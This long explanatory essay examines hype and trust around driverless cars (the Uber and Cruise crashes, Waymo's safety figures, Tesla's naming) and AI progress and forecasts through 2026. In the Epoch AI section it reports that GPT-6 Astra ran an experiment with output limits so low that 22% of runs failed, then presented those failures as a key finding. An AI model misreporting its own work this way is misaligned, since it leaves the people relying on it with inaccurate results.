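Google was about three years late. The others in the table missed by more or gave up. But a missed date is weak evidence about safety, since a company may be late because its cars are dangerous or because it refuses to release them until they are safe.

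The public seems to have believed the forecasts that driverless cars were coming more than the assurances that they would be safe. In a survey by AAA, the American motoring club, 55% of people expected most cars to be able to drive themselves by 2029, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Only 19% would have been comfortable putting their families in a self-driving car.

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing.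 Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for when the software was driving. The investigators criticised Uber's assessment of the risks, its supervision of its operators and Arizona's lax oversight.

AAA surveyed drivers about self-driving cars three months before the crash and again a few weeks after it. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who would be afraid to ride in one rose from 63% to 73%. In April, 63% of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near one.

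A rise of ten percentage points is too large to be sampling error alone. But the share had fallen by 15 points during 2017, when nothing comparably dramatic had happened, so other things besides the crash could move it. A Tesla driver using Autopilot had also died in California five days after Herzberg, and AAA's question did not distinguish between the companies. AAA's director of automotive engineering concluded that any incident involving an autonomous vehicle was likely to shake trust, but one before-and-after comparison cannot support a claim that broad.

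### What Cruise left out

In July 2023 Cruise ran full-page newspaper advertisements under the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

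Cruise met regulators the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, later said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging to officials who might have missed it. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

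The crash alone would have raised only limited doubts about Cruise's competence, since a human driver had caused the first impact and no company had promised that its cars would never hit anyone. The omission raised doubts about Cruise's honesty, and so about everything else it had told regulators. Its chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The loss of trust was therefore one of several causes of the closure.

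### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo publishes the most detailed evidence on whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less common. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less common, and the published figures imply about 3 such crashes, when human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo counts all crashes in each category, whoever was at fault.

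The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries in this way, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to Waymo.

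The human benchmark varies more between cities than Waymo's crash rate does. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark was 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. The reduction was therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. The headline figure of 82% is an average over the places where Waymo has chosen to operate, so it would change if the mix of cities changed.

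Other limits bias the comparison in different directions. None of these cities gets much snow. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, though human drivers crash more often late at night. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, partly addresses that last objection. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. No similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers is possible, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

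Waymo does not yet give a separate figure for deaths, because it has not driven far enough. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far would be enough. Americans died in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, the probability of no deaths in *n* million miles would be e^(−0.0109*n*), which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A company would therefore have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were less deadly than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but not without a death. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, even if the driverless car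 did nothing wrong.

These figures come from a source with a stake in the results, but they are much stronger evidence than a statement that the cars are safe. Federal rules require companies to report these crashes, Waymo publishes its data for others to reanalyse, and its employees have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. An unsafe fleet would have struggled to produce the same record. The results have held up as the service has grown. In a paper covering the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. After almost five times as many miles, the reductions were 93% and 96%.

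People reasonably expect more from safe driving than a low crash rate. Robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses with their stop signs out and through active police scenes. These incidents don't appear in crash statistics unless someone gets hurt.

### Tesla's names

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. A Level 4 car drives itself in some conditions and needs no attention from anyone inside, and a Level 5 car would do so in all conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. The systems Tesla sold as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were Level 2.

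In December 2025, the California DMV announced that these names were misleading and unlawful, adopting the decision of an administrative law judge who had heard the case in July (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla's website had also described the system as designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", though the cars could not drive themselves then or when the agency ruled. According to Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Lord Phillips, by contrast, found no such intention among the British officials who had vouched for the safety of beef.

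The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV set aside the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the sales licence. According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla avoided suspension by dropping the name from its Californian marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving".

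Tesla's customers have had less success. A group of Californian buyers is suing over the claim, dating from October 2016, that their cars had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October a federal appeals court stopped thousands of them from suing as a group because they could not show that every buyer had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and Tesla denies the allegations. The buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Master and Resnik described a similar difficulty in measuring the effects of hype.

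Misleading names can also lead people to trust a system too much and believe assurances they should doubt. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that in AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without any supervision.

### Fear and trust since 2016

AAA's yearly surveys are the longest record of how Americans feel about riding in a self-driving car. Three-quarters of drivers were afraid to in the first of them, in 2016, according to Automotive Fleet. Fear had changed little a year later, and it has gone up and down since:

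| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car | Crash in the months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | – | |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | Uber, March 2018 |
| Early 2022 | 55% | 15% | |
| January 2023 | 68% | 9% | |
| January 2024 | 66% | 9% | Cruise, October 2023 |
| Early 2025 | About 60% | 13% | |

*Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (Automotive Fleet, 2019) reported that fear was still above 70% in early 2019, so the increase after the Uber crash lasted for most of a year at least. The increase had disappeared by 2022, a better recovery than trust asymmetry might suggest. The largest rise in the table, 13 points, came before the Cruise crash, and fear was slightly lower in the survey after it, so crashes evidently explain only part of the pattern. The samples are also fairly small. Kelley Blue Book reports that the 2025 survey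 had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so changes of two or three points are within the margin of error.

Between April 2018 and early 2025, the share of drivers who were afraid of self-driving cars fell by about 13 points, but the share who would trust one also fell, from 20% to 13%. The share who said they were unsure grew from 7% to about a quarter, making up the difference. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, Puma's account of the 2025 results, reports that trust was up from 9% the year before. Even so, 53% of drivers said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

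*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, reports a separate yearly survey of about 2,000 drivers that asks about each level of automation. Over those years, trust in Level 2 to prevent crashes rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with fully automated robotaxis also fell, though comfort with fully automated trains rose. Waymo's driverless mileage was growing quickly over the same period, so these results suggest that a good record may not build trust by itself.

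The foundation also followed 316 people who answered both early and late in the period. Of those who first preferred a Level 5 car, 57% later chose a lower level, but this is weak evidence of disillusionment because people who start at the top of a scale can only stay or move down. The people who started at Level 4 are more informative because they could move either way. Of these, 57% moved down and 10% moved up, though there were only about 60 of them. The foundation suggested that news of crashes and of robotaxis passing school buses might explain the public's doubts, but did not test this.

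### Has the record persuaded anyone?

In Los Angeles, Waymo has driven 67 million miles with 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Yet only 9% of 1,280 county residents surveyed between February and May 2026 considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). The University of Southern California researchers could not tell whether people distrusted the technology or worried about how other drivers would react to it. Only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year. More residents thought a driverless car safe from harassment or crime (23%) than thought so of an Uber or Lyft with a driver (17%), which suggests that they did not simply dislike robotaxis.

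People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had ridden in one, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of this gap must exist because nervous people avoid riding. Even if riding caused all of it, too few people have ridden to change the national figure much.

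People can also become more willing to use a service while its reputation gets worse. In 2026 Americans' general impression of Waymo declined while more of them said they would consider using it, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*. A person can dislike a company, or the idea of empty cars on her street, and still think the ride is safe enough.

One explanation for the persistent doubts is that "safer than a human driver" doesn't impress people who think they drive better than most. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) gives this illusion as the reason that adoption is slower than it should be. The illusion may contribute, but being somewhat better than average would not justify the doubt, because on Waymo's figures a driver would need to have injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average to match its cars.

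A simpler possibility is that few people know the figures, or that they doubt the figures apply to them. Someone in Minnesota, for example, has good reason to ask whether they hold in snow. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tend to think they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Waymo's data suggest that its cars became safer than human-driven ones some time ago, though on wider American streets. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most uneasy, at 73%.

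People may also want more than a low crash rate. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability for the companies that run them. Slovic's students likewise responded best to local control over a nuclear plant.

### Does one company's failure hurt the others?

Regulators mostly treated the companies separately. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing after Herzberg's death, but Waymo started a commercial service in the Phoenix suburbs nine months later, at first with safety drivers. When the California DMV suspended Cruise, Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 another state regulator allowed it to expand into Los Angeles. Officials could judge the companies separately because they had crash reports and permit files for each one, and because Cruise's offence concerned its own disclosures.

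It is harder to tell whether the public makes the same distinction. AAA asks about self-driving vehicles in general, so a respondent who distrusts only Tesla and one who distrusts the whole industry may give the same answer. The rise in fear after the Uber crash suggests that a crash can damage trust beyond the company involved, since most of the drivers surveyed had no prospect of riding in an Uber test car. The same survey showed no visible change after the Cruise crash. People may have stopped paying attention to robotaxi crashes, or they may have lost trust only in Cruise.

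Some signs suggest that the public does tell companies apart. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes an American survey in which 87% of respondents were concerned about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis, more than for any other company's, and 72% said the service lowered their trust in Tesla. But 81% also agreed with a ruling that Tesla's product names may mislead, and people who have just heard about a ruling against a company are likely to judge it harshly. Asking the same people the same neutral questions about Tesla and Waymo, before and after one of them had a crash, would provide much better evidence.

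## The AI boom since 2022: forecasts, the doubts of 2025 and the advances of 2026

Driverless cars had a single task, and anyone could count their crashes. It is much harder to tell how far chatbot makers' promises have come true, because chatbots can attempt almost any kind of office work. The makers' record matters for judging safety claims because many warnings about AI assume that its abilities will keep growing quickly.

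OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one bank's estimate 100 million people were using it two months later. Forecasts soon became bolder. In March 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that this kind of AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2022 their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In late 2023, when 2,778 researchers answered, that date moved to 2047. But in the same 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance of fully automating every occupation was 2116, although a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. Expert forecasts that depend so much on wording are weak evidence about dates.

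The heads of the leading companies expected more, and sooner. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the CEOs of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later that was plainly untrue of the software industry as a whole, though Amodei maintained it had come true inside Anthropic.

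### Two views from April 2025

*AI 2027* describes, almost month by month, a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own programming, then its own research, and has superhuman AI before the end of 2027. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down and keeps control. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before the scenario was published. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction of the date. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

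The same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because better methods first have to be turned into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected caution to slow adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous.

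The two texts disagree most about AI research. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new system safely, but a company that builds AI can use it the day it works. Slow adoption elsewhere does little to hold back AI research if AI can do most of that research, but the research speeds up much less if it depends on slow experiments or on judgment that AI lacks. The texts disagree less about the near term than their titles suggest, since *AI 2027* described the AI agents of 2025 as impressive in theory and unreliable in practice.

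### GPT-5 and the company pilots

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to having an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Several charts in the launch presentation had bars that did not match their numbers. The component meant to send hard questions to a slower, more capable model failed for part of the first day, and Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users were also angry that OpenAI had withdrawn an older model whose manner they liked, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. Many commentators concluded that progress had stalled, and some American officials cited that conclusion in policy arguments.

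The best available measurements did not show a stall. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation METR, had introduced the 50% time horizon. They timed skilled people on software tasks, recorded which tasks each model completed, and fitted a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied among tasks of similar length. Among tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

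The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. On that trend, the best model in August would have had a horizon of about 1 hour 40 minutes. GPT-5 was therefore somewhat ahead of the trend, though METR's margin of error was wide enough to include that figure. Part of the disappointment probably came from timing, because OpenAI had released several improved models since GPT-4 and users compared GPT-5 with a model only a few months old.

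Two weeks after the launch, newspapers covered a report from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. *The GenAI Divide* stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from their spending on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Its researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 managers at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. They counted a project as successful if it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

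The 95% figure is much weaker than the headlines implied. It concerned tools built or bought for a particular business task. About 60% of organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use, so by the report's figures about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. General chatbots did better, with nearly 40% of organisations deploying them. People at conferences are not a random sample of managers, and a few months is a short time to find an effect on profit. The researchers also found that employees at over 90% of companies were using personal chatbots for work, and any time this saved would be hard to see in company accounts. NANDA also had an interest in the findings, because it was developing infrastructure for AI agents and the report recommended agents that learn and remember as the remedy.

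Better-designed research also gave reason for doubt. In a METR experiment published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. For each task, they were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The study was small and tested the tools of early 2025, but it showed that users' estimates of their gains can be badly wrong.

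By then there was also talk of a bubble. Altman himself said in August 2025 that investors were overexcited, and in October the Bank of England warned that share prices could fall sharply if hopes for AI faded. But a crash in AI shares would have been weak evidence about what the models could do. Investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s and on internet companies in 2000, yet both technologies spread. Investors were still eager in November 2026, when MIT Technology Review called Anthropic's first sale of shares a blockbuster, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

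### What the models could do by late 2026

In May 2026 METR began warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and it then built harder ones. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on the new tasks. If the earlier trend of doubling every seven months had continued from March 2025, the figure would have been about seven hours.

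Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that some people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that remained untested.

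Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth from 2025 onward, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

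Forecasters had trouble keeping up with AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, posted in early 2026, describes a forecast that the longest time horizon of any model would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with 40 hours as a high guess. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model had reached 12 hours, up from five. The forecaster thought the prediction had been too cautious, but it was close to the 27-hour horizon in November. The two horizons are based on different sets of tasks, so the comparison is only approximate.

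Mathematics provided results that did not depend on timing people's work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof. In October the company posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given a model. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

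### A forecast that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has published dated forecasts for different milestones since *AI 2027* and revised them several times. The "automated coder" milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone is reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

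| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

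In the scenario, programming was automated in early 2027, so a median of late 2029 looked like a retreat, and critics treated it as one. Some of the difference came from comparing a most likely year with a median. The forecasts began moving back toward earlier dates with the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

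The large change in November came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance. They now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

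These dates are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The forecasters' main model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up. But the model had given this speed-up a very low probability, so it may have other errors that discarding the non-matching runs doesn't fix. Simpler extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One of them relied on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues warned that these estimates might be too optimistic, and METR's 2025 experiment shows how people can overestimate this help.

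Still, the group gave dates and probabilities, moved its forecasts later or earlier as progress seemed to slow or speed up, and wrote down its reasons each time. This is close to the record-keeping that Grace recommended to people who give warnings.

### Where the models still fall short

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its researchers graded the results against the standard they expect of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

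A second round in November covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, at about 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

This is strong evidence that benchmarks overstate how well AI does whole jobs, but the count of zero partly reflects how Epoch AI runs the test. Before the October round, it dropped the task of making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, models will always appear unable to do the ones that remain.

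A result that meets 80% of the requirements may also be worth far less than 80% of a finished one, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. An employer can hand a task over only once the model reliably gets all of it right. Models can therefore improve for years while returns stay low, which would explain many of the failed pilots of 2025 even if the technology had not stalled.

METR found a similar weakness in its own field. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But the best recent models reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

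Companies' records of their own AI use also suggest that benchmarks overstate how long a task models can complete in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons for the same models at an 80% success rate. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is real, but its size depends heavily on the 80% threshold. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign are impossible as written, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam acknowledges this problem, and also that Anthropic, which has published less, may be ahead of the other two.

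Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then train a model by rewarding correct results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the speed-up may not extend to other work. Progress also differs between those two fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

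### Does the hype-cycle curve fit?

AI models kept becoming more capable through 2025, and faster than before, even as business opinion of generative AI slumped. Gartner placed the technology in the trough of its hype cycle that year, which fairly described what business commentators were saying in August. GPT-5 had disappointed many of its users, and most pilots had yet to produce a return. But neither the reaction to one product nor the returns on pilots are a good measure of how capable the underlying models were becoming.

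The curve fits one conversation about generative AI in business and not much else. Funders withdrew in the AI winters, but this time they kept spending. Expectations did not settle at a sober level either. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project was more confident of 2027 than when it wrote the scenario. If its forecasts represent wider expectations, those expectations slipped by a year or two and recovered within months, mostly because of new measurements. Other audiences may have followed a different path, and nobody has tracked them all with the same question.

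The slump of 2025 gave people little reason to discount warnings about AI that could automate research, since neither a clumsy launch nor a survey of managers could show that AI's abilities were improving more slowly. The 2026 results should strengthen those warnings, but Epoch AI's test still counts against predictions that companies will soon replace most office workers.

### "Deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) gives a different account of the boom in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, where he defines deep hype as long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation. Ordinary hype promises a product soon, so customers find out whether it works, whereas deep hype places its promise in an undefined future and leaves uncertain what AGI is, what it will be for and when it will come, so nobody can check the promise now. Investment and belief can then continue however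 many products disappoint. He contrasts vague technologies with narrowly defined ones such as insulin, whose promoters find it harder to recover from a failure.

This explains well why one bad launch lowered expectations of AGI so little. It also resembles Ruef and Markard's finding that expectations of a whole field outlast those of a single project. But the paper is theoretical. Belsunces Gonçalves analysed statements by people promoting AGI and did not measure whether vagueness kept investors loyal. Investors may have stayed because the models were improving.

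The 2026 results make his claim that AGI lacked technical feasibility much harder to maintain, because AI systems can now solve famous open problems and do a day's programming. The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is also the opposite of deep hype, since everyone will be able to check it by January 2028. A promise made in 2023 to prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 would still have been hype, though, because it lacked evidence at the time. AGI is also still vague enough for a company to announce its arrival or postpone it when convenient. The idea of deep hype remains useful for judging claims, including warnings, that have no date and no test.

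### What insiders expect and what the public expects

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought this about their own work.

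The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. But their experience of using AI was very different. 26% of Americans who use AI at work said it cut some task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

Staff may be better informed, since they see models before release and do the kind of work AI does best. But that experience may also lead them to generalise too readily from programming to other jobs. They also chose to work at Anthropic, and many will profit if it succeeds. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it covers only one company.

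*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how the gap affects warnings. A manager who uses a chatbot for emails and searches finds it modestly useful and doesn't understand the hype. If the company that makes it warns of catastrophe, she may take the warning for hypocrisy or advertising. Her experience is good evidence about the product she uses but poor evidence about unreleased models, which she has no way of seeing for herself. Anthropic also blacked out most of the evidence that would have helped her in the most detailed outside assessment of how fast its research is accelerating.

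## Developers' warnings about their own products, from GPT-2 to 2026

Nuclear officials and British ministers lost trust by reassuring people too much. AI developers also offer reassurance, but since 2019 they have repeatedly warned the public that their own products might be dangerous. Some people see these warnings as candid, while others see them as advertising.

### GPT-2 and "criti-hype"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several plausible paragraphs. The company released only a version less than a tenth of the full size, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Many headlines said that OpenAI thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, which was blunter than the company's own wording.

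OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two young computer scientists had already published a copy made with about $50,000 of computing. Researchers at Cornell had people rate the credibility of the models' writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so releasing the full model probably added little risk from more convincing text.

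OpenAI had not said how much misuse it expected or how likely it was, so the quiet months couldn't show that its warning was a false alarm. As with a storm warning, a precaution as small as a nine-month delay could have been worthwhile even if serious misuse was unlikely. Still, OpenAI gained enormous publicity for a text generator, and other researchers at the time accused it of exaggerating.

Vinsel's 2021 essay on criti-hype mainly criticized academics and journalists, who in his view believed companies' boasts, spread them as dangers and neglected duller problems that already existed. Vice later interviewed him for a podcast that applied the idea to AI, and introduced it by remarking that people predict ruin "when they're selling something". That charge is more serious than Vinsel's, because a company that turns its own boast into a warning may profit from it, whereas a journalist who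 believes the boast is only mistaken. But a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates what the product can do, and knowing who benefits from the warning can't settle whether it does.

### The two letters of 2023

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

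In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. None of the three had signed the March letter, which called on them to stop work, while the May statement required nothing specific of them. An executive who feared AI but thought a pause would only help careless rivals might make the same choice, as might one who wanted to sound responsible without committing to anything, so the signatures are weak evidence of either motive.

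The public seemed receptive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the May statement.

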